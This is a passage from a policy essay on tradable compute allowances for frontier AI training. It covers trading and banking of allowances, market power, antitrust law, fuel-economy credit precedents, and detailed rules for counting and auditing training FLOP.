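Whichever method the regulator uses to allocate the allowance, developers can concentrate it afterwards through trade. Suppose four developers, Ash, Elm, Oak and Fir, each hold an allowance of 10^27 FLOP and have nothing banked. Ash buys all of Elm's and Oak's allowances and uses 3 × 10^27 FLOP in one training run that year. Fir keeps its allowance, and the industry's total is still 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

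A developer relying on saving would have to wait until its third year to do this run. Transfers let Ash pool several companies' allowances instead of several years of its own, so it doesn't have to give up any training first. Ash could also combine transfers with saving. If Ash, Elm and Oak all saved for two years with full carry-over, Ash could buy the others' balances and new allowances in the third year and use 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

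Developers can use trade to get around a ban on saving. Suppose unused allowance expires every December, and Elm wants to train this year while Ash would rather wait. Ash gives Elm its allowance now in return for Elm's next one. Next year Ash has two allowances, the same as if it had saved its own with full carry-over. Developers can't all do this, because each needs a partner that prefers the opposite year, and the industry's total use in any year still can't exceed that year's allowance. But a regulator that relies on expiry or decay to limit the largest run would have to restrict such swaps or add a per-run cap.

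### Market power with few traders

Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) gives economists' standard account of a dominant trader. In his model, many small firms take the price of a permit as given, while one large firm knows that its own trades will change the price. Hahn found that the large firm has a reason to distort the market unless the regulator initially gives it exactly as many permits as it would use under perfect competition. If it gets fewer, it keeps the price low by buying too few, and if it gets more, it keeps the price high by selling too few.

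To see this with the earlier figures, replace Elm with a group of small developers whose combined demand is the same. Under perfect competition, Ash would always end up with fifteen of the 20 units, at a price of $40 million each. When Ash takes its effect on the price into account, the result depends on what it received:

| Ash's first allocation | What Ash trades | Price per unit | Units Ash uses |
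|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Buys 3.3 | $33 million | 13.3 |
| 15 | Nothing | $40 million | 15 |
| 20 | Sells 3.3 | $47 million | 16.7 |

In the first row, Ash gains about $67 million from trade, compared with $50 million under perfect competition. The small developers' gain falls from $50 million to $22 million.

This is inefficient if the only aim is to maximize profit from the 20 units. If Ash's training is more dangerous than the others', the first row is better for safety than perfect competition, because less allowance reaches Ash. The last row is worse for both profit and safety. So a regulator that gave the leader a large free share based on its past use would have less reason to expect trade to spread the allowance around.

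AI would have few of the small traders that Hahn's model needs. Montero's survey finds that theory offers much less guidance when every trader is large, because many outcomes are possible. In the four-developer example, Ash might need both Elm's and Oak's allowances for its planned run. Whichever company sells last could then demand most of the profit, or refuse to sell and leave Ash with allowance it bought from the other company but doesn't need. Markets with few traders can also have very little trading. When Wisconsin let polluters along the Fox River trade permits in the early 1980s, the gains were supposed to be large, but the only documented trade was between a paper mill and a municipal wastewater plant.

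The sulphur market is more reassuring. Four companies received 43 percent of the permits for 1995 to 1999, and Montero reports no indication that they manipulated the market. They were heavy buyers from 2000 and also made large sales, which doesn't fit what his theory predicts for a buyer trying to hold prices down. But other companies received over half of the 1995 to 1999 permits, and he notes that nobody had done the most direct test, comparing permit prices with each company's cost of cutting emissions.

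Banking gives a large seller more power and a large buyer less. Montero describes a model, developed with Matti Liski, in which companies start with a stock of permits and use it up over several years. A large buyer can't keep the price low for long, because small firms expect it to come back for more and hold on to their permits. A large seller can release its stock slowly. In a numerical example, a company that held the entire stock raised the initial price by 55 percent and made compliance cost 28 percent more than it should have. One that started with none lowered the initial price by only about 4 percent and made compliance cost 7 percent more. A developer with a large saved balance could therefore be a bigger problem than one that wants to buy.

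### Buying allowance to starve a rival

A developer might also buy allowance to stop a competitor from using it. Misiolek and Elder raised this possibility for pollution permits in 1989, in work that Montero reviews. A company can raise its competitors' costs by buying more permits or selling fewer, if those competitors need permits to make their products.

Suppose Fir needs extra allowance to train a model that would take $500 million of profit from Ash. Ash buys all 20 units from Elm and Oak, although it needs only ten. At $40 million each, the other ten cost $400 million, which is worthwhile if it stops Fir's model. Ash has to use those ten units or lose them if allowances expire, but if it can bank them for next year, blocking Fir costs it little more than a year's interest.

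How much of the allowance Ash can acquire depends on how it is first allocated. Under equal shares, Fir starts with ten units and can refuse to sell them. In an auction, Fir starts with none, and a rich competitor could outbid it for every unit.

A regulator would find this hard to prove. Montero doubts that one can infer such a strategy from trading patterns alone, since raising competitors' costs may not change which companies buy and which sell. Ash could say that it was saving for a large run, and that might be true.

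Companies can also use permits to raise prices in other markets. In California, power producers traded permits to emit nitrogen oxides and sold electricity in a market with too little competition. Kolstad and Wolak, whose work Montero discusses, found that in 2000 and 2001 the producers used high permit prices to justify higher bids for their electricity. An AI company might similarly use the price of compute permits to justify charging customers more.

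### Being paid not to train

But trade also lets a developer earn money by not training. In the four-developer example, Elm and Oak would each receive $400 million by selling ten units at $40 million each. A company that thinks its safeguards are inadequate could use the money to improve them and keep paying its staff. Without trade, it has to explain to investors why it is giving up revenue without compensation.

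A lagging developer may have even more reason to sell, because it can learn from the leaders while it waits. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical developers, one of which waits a few months and then buys the same training data and practice tasks for a tenth of the price. The developer that waited gets the same results and can spend the savings on something else. A company in that position might sell this year's allowance, copy what worked and train next year.

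The effect of a sale on safety depends on who sells. If a lagging developer sells to a leader, the most advanced model gets further ahead. If a cautious developer sells, a competitor may train in its place, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's delay. I would therefore give more weight to the right to save than to the right to sell. Selling is most useful for a developer that wants to leave frontier training and has no future use for its savings.

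### Limits on transfers

A holding limit is the simplest way to stop one developer from collecting everyone's allowance. If no company may hold more than 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, Ash can buy only half of Elm's allowance. The regulator would have to count everything Ash acquires over the whole year, or Ash could buy half an allowance, use it and buy another half. The regulator should also count purchases separately from savings. Otherwise, a developer that paused for a year could exceed the limit with only its own allowance.

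The regulator could instead review each transfer, allowing a sale to a small developer and refusing one that would give Ash three allowances. But it would have to judge Ash's motives, and a government might use the power to help a company it favoured.

A discount on transferred allowance needs no such judgement. Suppose a buyer receives half a unit for every unit it buys. Ash could still buy everything Elm and Oak have, but it would have 2 × 10^27 FLOP in total instead of 3 × 10^27, and the industry's total would fall from 4 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^27.

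The discount would also reduce how much companies want to trade. In the original two-company example, Elm would sell two units instead of five and only one would reach Ash, leaving Ash with eleven units to use and Elm with eight. If each of Ash's units does three times as much expected harm as Elm's, the total harm is 41, compared with 50 under free trade and 40 with no trade. The discount therefore removes nearly all the extra harm from trading, but it applies equally when a leader sells to a safer or smaller company.

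None of these rules works if Ash can buy Elm, or if Ash, Elm and Oak train a model together and each covers a third of the compute from its own account. The joint run would total 3 × 10^27 FLOP without any transfer of allowance. The regulator could count companies under common control as one developer, with one share and one holding limit, which would also deal with splitting. For joint runs, it could deduct the full total from every participant's account. Each of the three would then need 3 × 10^27 FLOP in its own account, so they would gain nothing by pooling.

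"Common control" is hard to define, because one investor may own part of several developers, and a developer may depend on another company for its chips. If the regulator treats companies as related above a certain level of ownership, they can keep their stakes just below that level. Deducting the full compute of a joint run from every participant's allowance would also discourage joint runs that help safety. Exempting those runs would create the same labelling problem as safety credits.

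I think the best of these options is to limit purchases and set strict rules on affiliates and joint runs. The discount is a useful addition if the regulator is confident that buyers are usually the more dangerous developers.

### Fuel-economy credits

American carmakers have traded savings of this kind for over a decade. The government sets an average fuel economy standard for each company's new vehicles, and a company that beats it earns credits. According to the ICCT, a clean transport research organisation, a 1975 law let a company move its own credits up to three model years forward or back. A 2007 law let companies trade credits with one another, starting with model year 2011. A company can now carry credits forward for five model years.

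Carmakers used their right to save fuel-economy credits very differently. The Department of Energy's *Most Manufacturers Have Positive CAFE Credit Balances* (2015) shows that Toyota had more than 100 million credits at the end of model year 2013 and had neither bought nor sold any since 2010. Tesla makes only electric cars, so it didn't need its credits. It sold all but 1,271 of them to Fiat Chrysler, Mercedes and Ferrari. An AI company that had stopped frontier training could sell its allowance as Tesla did, while one that feared a failed run or a tighter cap might hold a large balance as Toyota did.

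The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel credit scheme for greenhouse gases shows how few companies such a market may have. In 2016 it had three sellers and three buyers, according to Resources' *Agencies Should Account for Credit Trading in Estimating Costs of CAFE Compliance*. Resources reports that for the 2017 compliance year, Honda (5.9 million tonnes) and Tesla (2.5 million) sold credits to Fiat Chrysler, and Toyota sold credits to Volkswagen and Jaguar Land Rover. Fiat Chrysler mostly made heavy vehicles, and the credits let it keep doing so.

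The regulator's record-keeping is another useful precedent. According to FindLaw's copy of the fuel-economy rules, companies must report each trade with the credits' type and year, and provide a signed contract. The rules make trades generally final, but if the seller earned its credits through error or fraud, the buyer has to give back the same number. With AI, this rule would give Ash a reason to check Elm's safety research before buying allowance that Elm had earned with it, though it couldn't undo a model that Ash had already trained.

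In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the fuel-economy standard to zero. Companies that fell short had been buying Tesla's credits instead of paying fines (Michigan Public, *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies*, 2025), and they no longer had a reason to. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also stopped sending companies letters about violations. According to Molla, in *Tesla's regulatory credit revenue — and profit — will likely plummet next quarter*, this left effectively no American market for the credits. Rivian, another electric-vehicle maker, lost $100 million in revenue. CBT News' *EV makers lose millions as Trump administration delays fuel economy enforcement* reports that Tesla cut its expected credit revenue by $1.1 billion.

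The value of a compute permit would depend on the penalty in the same way. If the fine for exceeding an allowance is $30 million a unit, and paying it settles the matter, no developer will pay $40 million for a permit. If the fine is zero, permits are worthless, however low the cap. The regulator could therefore make permits worthless just by no longer enforcing the limit, without cancelling anyone's balance the way regulators effectively did with the old sulphur permits.

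The government has since restricted credit trading. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed in September, says the programme had distorted manufacturers' design decisions. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* explains that companies may not trade credits earned from model year 2028 onwards. They can still use older credits for up to five model years, because NHTSA accepted that companies had invested on the basis of the old rules. NHTSA nonetheless expects those credits to lose much of their value, partly because the new standards are far easier to meet. The fleet-wide requirement for 2031 falls from 49.3 miles per gallon to 34.9.

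The rule took effect on 30 November. California and 25 other states, counties and cities have sued, according to AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026), while a trade group representing General Motors, Toyota and Ford has backed the government in court. Companies that sell credits have a reason to defend a scheme like this, but they may have less political influence than the companies that must buy them. In AI, the buyers would probably be the leading developers.

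### If companies set up the scheme themselves

A regulator has issued the allowances in all the examples so far. If developers instead agreed on the allowances among themselves, they might break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms.

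A private compute budget would be hard to keep out of the first group. The companies would decide together how much each could train, and each would promise to train less than it otherwise might. If Ash then bought Elm's allowance, one competitor would be paying another to produce less. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a plain restriction on output. A court would see an agreement to fund safety research together very differently if each company still chose its own pace. A compute budget can't leave that choice to each company, because its purpose is to limit the pace.

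Companies can still act alone. Anthropic needed no competitor's consent to delay its own training or to let independent evaluators into the company. For joint limits, Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, such as mediation or an antitrust waiver. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint work between competitors, but Holland & Knight says it would only partially cover pacing agreements.

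A law that sets the allowances, or tells an agency to set them, would give companies the strongest protection against antitrust suits. Each developer would then be obeying a public limit and would not need to negotiate one with its competitors. Congress would also have approved allowance sales that followed the scheme's rules. If officials only encouraged a private agreement, companies would have much less protection, since customers or excluded competitors could still sue.

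Even a law of this kind would have to specify which dealings between developers it permits. Two companies that agreed not to bid against each other at an allowance auction would still be rigging bids. In a swap of this year's allowance for next year's, like the one between Ash and Elm, each company would also learn when the other planned to train. The regulator could reduce that problem by running an exchange where developers trade anonymously.

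## What has to be charged to the account

An allowance of 10^27 FLOP a year could be tight or generous, depending on which FLOP the regulator deducts. If it deducts only the FLOP used in the final training run, the allowance supports several times as much work as it would if data generation and experiments counted too.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer has an allowance of 10^27 FLOP a year. It uses 1 × 10^26 FLOP for a model's final training run, 2 × 10^26 to generate synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces), and 7 × 10^26 for experiments, including runs that fail.

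| Rule | What the regulator charges | Charge in FLOP | Such models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The final run | 1 × 10^26 | 10 |
| Middle | The final run and synthetic data | 3 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Broad | Everything, including experiments | 10 × 10^26 | 1 |

To allow one such model a year, the regulator could issue 10^26 FLOP under the narrow rule, 3 × 10^26 under the middle rule or 10^27 under the broad rule. These allowances are equivalent only while the developer keeps the same mix of work, and each rule gives it a reason to change that mix. Under the narrow rule, it could double its experiments without using any of its allowance and probably get a better model from a final run of the same size. Under the broad rule, it could forgo experiments and new data to put the whole 10^27 into one run.

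The choice of rule also affects companies differently. Suppose a follower copies its rivals' methods and needs only 1 × 10^26 FLOP for experiments, with the other figures unchanged. The broad rule then charges it 4 × 10^26 FLOP per model, so it can train two models a year while the leader trains one. Under the narrow rule, each company can train ten a year.

### How much compute goes into final runs

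The final run in this example takes a tenth of the developer's R&D compute, in line with Calero's estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, to Epoch AI's earlier figure for OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs from the FLOP used to train each company's published models, the rental price of chips and the chips' likely utilization.

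| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax (a year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai (a year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

Final runs accounted for a minority of spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, which is probably too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent.

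In theory, followers should need fewer experiments because they can copy the leaders. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

The most important limitation for a compute budget is that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix errors or wait for the next job. If final runs take 10 percent of the money but get twice as many FLOP per dollar as other research, they account for about 18 percent of the FLOP. A developer that gave up all other research could then make its final run about five and a half times larger, compared with ten times if the shares of money and FLOP were the same.

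Whether a regulator should charge experiments to the account depends partly on how much compute new ideas need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the FLOP used to develop 36 pre-training improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. His analysis gives little reason to expect that compute caps alone would hold back such work much. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute needed doubled each year. If that continued, an experiment that uses 1 percent of a fixed allowance today would have a counterpart that uses 8 percent in three years, so a rule that counted experiments would become more restrictive over time.

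### Three sets of guidance

Nobody has written counting rules for a compute budget, but several organisations have written them for thresholds. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a 2025 research paper, has the most demanding rules. Its seven principles cover what developers should count and how they should count and report it. The first is to count all the costs and compute spent on a project. Another allows practical approximations, since a developer does not need to track every minor operation.

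The paper disagrees with the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major AI companies that had published the only open guidance the paper's authors knew of. The Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends counting only what goes into the final model. The third set is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to tell whether a model has crossed the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

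The three differ most over work that helps a developer without ending up in the model:

| Item | *Practical Principles* | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | Count | Leave out if nothing reaches the final model | Leave out if they only teach people something |
| Discarded branches | Count | Leave out | Leave out if they only teach people something |
| Recomputation | Count, on a literal reading of the first principle | Leave out | Leave out |
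| Private synthetic data | Count | No specific rule | Count, including rejected samples |
| Training of teacher models | Count | No specific rule | Leave out |
| Openly available models | Six-month rule for a developer's own releases | Count if the developer combines models and trains the result | Count if the developer reuses the weights |

A branch is an alternative version of a model that the developer trains for a while and may then abandon. Recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results during training and recalculating them when needed. This adds operations but doesn't improve the model, so the Forum and the Commission have a good reason not to count recomputation.

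In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Epoch AI points out that a strong teacher can make each FLOP of the student's training more effective, and that existing measures miss the teacher's contribution. According to *Practical Principles*, the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models. The final version excludes the compute used to train them but counts the compute they use to generate private data.

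Suppose training a teacher model takes 9 × 10^26 FLOP, using it to generate data for a student takes 5 × 10^25, and training the student takes another 5 × 10^25. Under the Commission's final rule, the student counts as a model of 10^26 FLOP, although the developer has used 10^27 in total.

The Commission treats public and private data differently. The compute used to generate synthetic data need not count if anyone can access the data, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. If a similar exemption applied to models as soon as they were released, a company could release its own teacher model and remove most of the compute from the student's total. A waiting period, such as the one in *Practical Principles*, makes that less attractive.

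### From a threshold to a budget

These rules can work for a threshold but be too lenient for a budget. A developer that crosses the European threshold has the same duties however far it exceeds it, so leaving some compute out of the count often makes no difference. Under a budget, each FLOP the regulator doesn't count leaves the developer one more to use elsewhere, and the developer can do as much uncounted computation as its chips allow.

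The compute charged to a model can depend heavily on whether discarded work counts. The European Commission (2025) gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten. The developer must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find those ten. The same reasoning applies to a developer that trains four branches of a model and keeps the best. If each branch takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer used 10^26 FLOP to find the best one, but the Forum would count only a quarter of that.

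Charging only for useful work also creates a timing problem, because the developer doesn't know which of the four branches it will keep until it has trained them all. The regulator could charge for all four as they run and refund the three discarded ones later, but the refund would let the developer use more compute in a year than its allowance.

The guidelines' rule for companies that modify someone else's model would cause more trouble in a budget. A company normally takes on the duties of a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a regulator applied that rule to a budget, a company could start from an open model trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP and add up to 10^27 FLOP of its own, the whole yearly allowance in the main example, without any of it counting against its budget.

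Accuracy also matters more for an account than for a threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure, so a developer that reports 10^27 FLOP could have used as much as 1.3 × 10^27. With a threshold, an error of that size matters mainly for models near the line. In an account with full carry-over, a developer whose reports were too low by that much every year would gain 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. The Forum would allow approximations only if they change the total by less than 5 percent, or less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP here.

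Charging compute to the developer instead of to each model removes some of these problems. Training the teacher in the earlier example takes 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator can deduct that amount when the training happens, whether or not the developer releases the teacher or uses it again. The regulator also doesn't have to decide which model an experiment belongs to if several later models benefit from it. This works only if the account covers unreleased models and research, as it does under the broad rule.

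### Saving without a bank

Even under the broad rule, a developer can save without any legal right to carry allowance forward. It can use this year's FLOP to make things that will still be useful next year, such as training data, experimental results, smaller models and checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model).

AI Futures Project worries about developers stockpiling data during a pause. Stockpiling could have a larger effect under a yearly allowance that expires. Suppose a developer with 10^27 FLOP a year spends its first year's allowance on experiments and data, and its second year's on one final run. It never exceeds its limit and banks nothing, but its final run is ten times the size of the one in the earlier example. A rolling limit wouldn't prevent this, since the developer uses exactly one allowance in each twelve months.

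Checkpoints allow a second kind of unofficial saving. A developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP this year, save it and continue with another 10^27 FLOP next year. The final model would then have received two years' worth of training compute, although no allowance carried over.

This is less useful than official banking when algorithms improve. Suppose again that efficiency triples each year, and that new methods work on an old checkpoint without loss. The table shows what each approach gives the developer for its second-year model, measured in units of 10^27 first-year FLOP:

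| Approach | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the second year's allowance | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| Continue from a checkpoint | 1 + 1 × 3 | 4 |
| Bank, with one-third carried over | (1/3 + 1) × 3 | 4 |
| Bank, with full carry-over | (1 + 1) × 3 | 6 |

The checkpoint has the same effect as a carry-over rate of 1/g, where g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year. If efficiency triples, the rate is one-third. This is because the developer trains the checkpoint with this year's algorithms but can use a banked FLOP with next year's. The checkpoint would often be worth less than this, since a new design may require training from scratch.

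Unofficial saving weakens the case for expiring allowances, because a regulator that chooses them to prevent a surge gets less protection than it expects. But it makes the rush in December less dangerous, because a developer with spare allowance near the deadline can generate data instead of starting a large run before its security is ready.

Opening balances would also be affected, because developers would begin the scheme with data, models and research results that had never been charged to an account. If they knew the starting date, they would have good reason to make as much useful data as they could beforehand, just as announcing a baseline year would encourage extra computing during that year.

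A regulator could charge for data when the developer trains on it rather than when the developer generates it. That would put the charge in the year of the large run, but someone would have to record the compute used to generate each dataset. The regulator would also have to decide whether to charge a developer once or three times for data it uses in three models.

### Charging a model for its whole history

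One proposal for regulating large runs would count all the computation in a run's causal history, including computation from before September 2021. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, or uses training data that another model wrote, the computation used to train that model would count. The same rule would apply to the models and data used to make that model, and so on back through earlier generations.

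The proposal has two thresholds. Inspectors must oversee a run above the first while it happens, and a run above the second needs special permission. A developer can avoid tracing the history if it starts only from random numbers and text that it can prove existed before September 2021.

This closes nearly every gap described so far. The charge for a training run includes the compute used to train any checkpoint it starts from and to generate any stockpiled synthetic data it uses. For a student model, the charge also includes all of the teacher's training compute, even if the teacher belongs to another company or is openly available.

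The burden would be very heavy, though. Chatbots may have written much of the text on today's internet, and a developer that collects a web page usually can't tell which model wrote it or how much compute that model took. The developer could use only older text, but its model would know nothing about later events or software. A small company that fine-tuned a large open model would inherit a total far beyond its own allowance, even if its own work took a day on a few chips.

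Double charging is a more basic problem if the regulator deducts these totals from an account. Suppose a developer trains one model a year with 10^27 FLOP of new compute, and each model learns from data that the previous one wrote:

| Model | New compute (10^27 FLOP) | Charge with full history (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

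The developer has used four units of compute, but the regulator has deducted ten. With an allowance of one unit a year and no savings, the developer couldn't even train the second model.

The original proposal uses the totals to decide whether a single run may go ahead, so this is not a flaw there. A budget would work better with two measures. The account should charge each FLOP once, when the developer uses it, and a per-run cap should count all the compute that has gone into the model, including earlier training. The fourth model above would then use one unit of allowance but count as four units toward the cap. The cap could count less of a model's history than the proposal does, covering reused weights and the developer's own data and teacher models but not everything on the web.

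### What counts as one operation

The rules also have to define FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the accounting still has technical ambiguities that need more precise definitions. One ambiguity is how to count a single instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which chips often use. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some measuring software counts it as one operation, while chip specifications usually count it as two. If the regulator didn't specify which count to use, one developer might report 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that another would report as 10^27.

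Number formats are harder to account for. A computer can store a number in 64 bits, or in as few as four if the developer accepts more rounding, and shorter formats are faster. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that the H800 chip does about 50 percent more operations per second at eight bits than at sixteen.

The Forum and the Commission both count every operation equally, whatever the format. The Forum's reason is that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. The causal-history proposal would instead convert them into "standard FLOPs" with these weights:

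| Format | Bits | Standard FLOPs for one multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 4 | 0.7 |
| FP8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1.2 |
| FP32 | 32 | 1.3 |
| FP64 | 64 | 1.33 |

An allowance of 1.2 × 10^27 standard FLOPs would cover 10^27 multiplications at 16 bits, 1.2 × 10^27 at eight bits or about 1.7 × 10^27 at four. The weights are only suggestions. Researchers could improve them by training models that differ only in number format and comparing how well they predict text.

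If the weights are roughly right, equal counting slightly favours longer formats. A developer that is short of allowance but has plenty of chips would choose a 16-bit format, because each operation improves the model more and uses no more allowance. The distortion seems small next to the tenfold gap between the narrow and broad rules. Equal counting is also simpler, and it avoids a dispute over the weights whenever someone invents a new format. Unusual chips could cause more difficulty, since some have a particular kind of model built into the hardware, and their operations may not be comparable with those of ordinary chips.

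The amount charged also depends on how compute is counted. The European Commission lets developers multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rougher method that leaves out that share. If chips reach 40 percent of their top speed, the rougher method gives a total two and a half times as high. A regulator that used it would charge for idle time, which is crude but gives developers a reason to reduce it. This would most affect experiments, where chips tend to be idle more often.

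### When outputs become training data

The hardest distinction to draw is between training a model and running one. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, where a model answers a user, from inference during training, where a developer runs a model and then trains on its answers. The chips do much the same work in both cases, but the developer uses the output differently.

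Inference during training has become a large part of development. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model partly on data from many runs of the earlier o1, and that xAI used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from the better attempts, so much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. A rule that charged only for the learning step would leave out most of this compute.

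A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers more quickly, and then repeat the process from that better starting point. Ord describes this as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. If the regulator treats the long reasoning as exempt inference, a developer could make much of its progress using compute that is not charged to the account.

Answers to customers are harder to account for, because the developer had a reason to produce them apart from training. Suppose a company uses 10^27 FLOP a year to serve customers and later trains on a tenth of the answers. The regulator could charge nothing, 10^26 FLOP for the answers used in training, or, if it applied the Commission's rule about rejected samples literally, all 10^27. Charging 10^26 seems fairest, since customers wanted the other answers anyway, but the company would have to track which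 answers it used. AI Futures Project's proposed ban on training with customer data would avoid that calculation, but developers would lose data that could make models more useful.

Internal inference raises a similar problem, because when an AI agent writes training software or plans an experiment, its compute helps make the next model even if none of its output becomes training data. The Commission's exclusion for lessons people learn doesn't clearly cover lessons an AI agent learns. As agents do more of the research, an account that leaves out their inference would cover a shrinking share of what drives progress.

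Longer reasoning can replace some training. Ord cites estimates that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundredfold. A developer that had used up its allowance could therefore still get better research from its existing models by running them longer. A broad rule would count this inference against the allowance when the developer's own staff or agents run it, but not when customers do.

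When some work is exempt and similar work is charged, developers have a reason to classify doubtful cases as exempt, and even honest engineers will disagree about some of them. The regulator can reduce the problem by making fewer distinctions. Under the narrow rule, it has to separate final runs from experiments, synthetic data, teacher models and internal inference. Under the broad rule, it mainly has to separate a developer's own work from its service to outside customers. Contracts and bills help to establish which is which, though someone still has to check the reported figures.

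The broad rule needs an exception for safety tests. The European Commission doesn't count compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as long as this work doesn't improve the model's capabilities. If a budget counted these tests in full, more thorough testing would leave a developer with less compute for training. Exempting a short list of approved tests would avoid most of that penalty and leave much less room for dispute than a general exemption for safety research.

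## Keeping and checking the balance

Once the regulator has decided which work counts against the budget, it needs a record of how much compute each developer has left. Keeping that record is ordinary bookkeeping, but checking whether a developer used as little compute as it reported is harder. Because banking lets developers carry over unused allowance, small undercounts each year can add up to enough for a large training run.

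### A working ledger

In one possible design, the regulator issues allowance in dated units of 10^25 FLOP, so a developer allowed 10^27 FLOP a year receives 100 units each January. Each unit keeps its full value until it expires at the end of the year after its issue.

Before a training run, the developer estimates how many FLOP it will take and reserves enough units. It can't sell those units or use them for another run. During the run, the developer reports its compute use and the regulator deducts units from the reservation. Afterwards, an auditor compares the reports with the job records, and the regulator corrects the deduction and releases any unused units. There are too many experiments to handle one by one, so the developer would reserve a block of units for each month's work.

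Suppose the developer in the main example saved its whole allowance in year 1. Its account for year 2 might look like this, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

| Date | Entry | Free year-1 units | Free year-2 units | Reserved units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Opening balance | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 January | Issue of 100 units | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 February | Reservation of 60 for a run | 40 | 100 | 60 |
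| February to May | Charge of 50 during the run | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 15 June | Settlement: 5 more charged, 5 released | 45 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 August | Sale of 10 units | 35 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 October | Conversion: 5 units for approved safety work | 35 | 105 | 0 |
| July to December | Charge of 30 for experiments | 5 | 105 | 0 |
| 31 December | Expiry of unused year-1 units | 0 | 105 | 0 |

The developer reported that the run took 50 units, but the auditor found that it took 55. The ten units the developer sold keep their original expiry date, so the buyer has to use them by December and would probably pay less for them than for new ones.

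The units in all accounts across the industry should equal those issued plus those earned through conversion, minus those charged or expired. The regulator can use this sum to catch clerical errors but not unreported runs.

Reserving an old unit should not stop it from expiring. Otherwise, a developer could keep its remaining year-1 units by reserving them in December for a run it had no plans to start. In this design, a unit expires unless the developer has used it by 31 December.

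### Which units to use first

The developer in the table uses its oldest units first, so only five expire. If it had to use its newest units first, the run and the experiments would take 85 year-2 units. It would then lose 90 year-1 units at the end of the year and keep only 20 units instead of 105.

A newest-first rule would make ordinary saving almost useless, because a developer would reach its old units only in a year when it used more than its new allowance. Its savings would mainly help with a sudden burst of training. An oldest-first rule is better for a regulator that wants to protect pauses without encouraging bursts.

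The order in which a developer uses its units doesn't matter if all units lose the same share of their value each year. At a carry-over rate of one-half, the 110 units left on 31 December would become 55 regardless of which ones the developer had used.

### Overdrafts

Developers can usually avoid overdrawing their accounts during a run. If a reservation runs low, the developer can add free units, buy more, or save a checkpoint and stop until it has enough.

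An overdraft is more likely to appear at settlement. Suppose a developer has three units left when an auditor finds that its last run used eight more units than it reported. Its balance is then minus five, and the regulator could deduct five units from its next allowance. That is probably enough of a penalty for an honest mistake, because better algorithms would have made those units more useful next year.

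One-for-one repayment might not deter a company that wants to finish a valuable model before its rivals. For errors above a set tolerance, the regulator could take two units for each missing one and block sales until the balance is positive. But repayment doesn't undo the training, so if the regulator is worried about the largest run, it has to make developers stop when their reservations run out and allow later repayment only for measurement errors.

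### Estimating use from the chips

An inspector can use the chip-counting method described earlier to estimate a developer's R&D compute without adding up its reports on each job:

R&D compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time, less external inference and idle time

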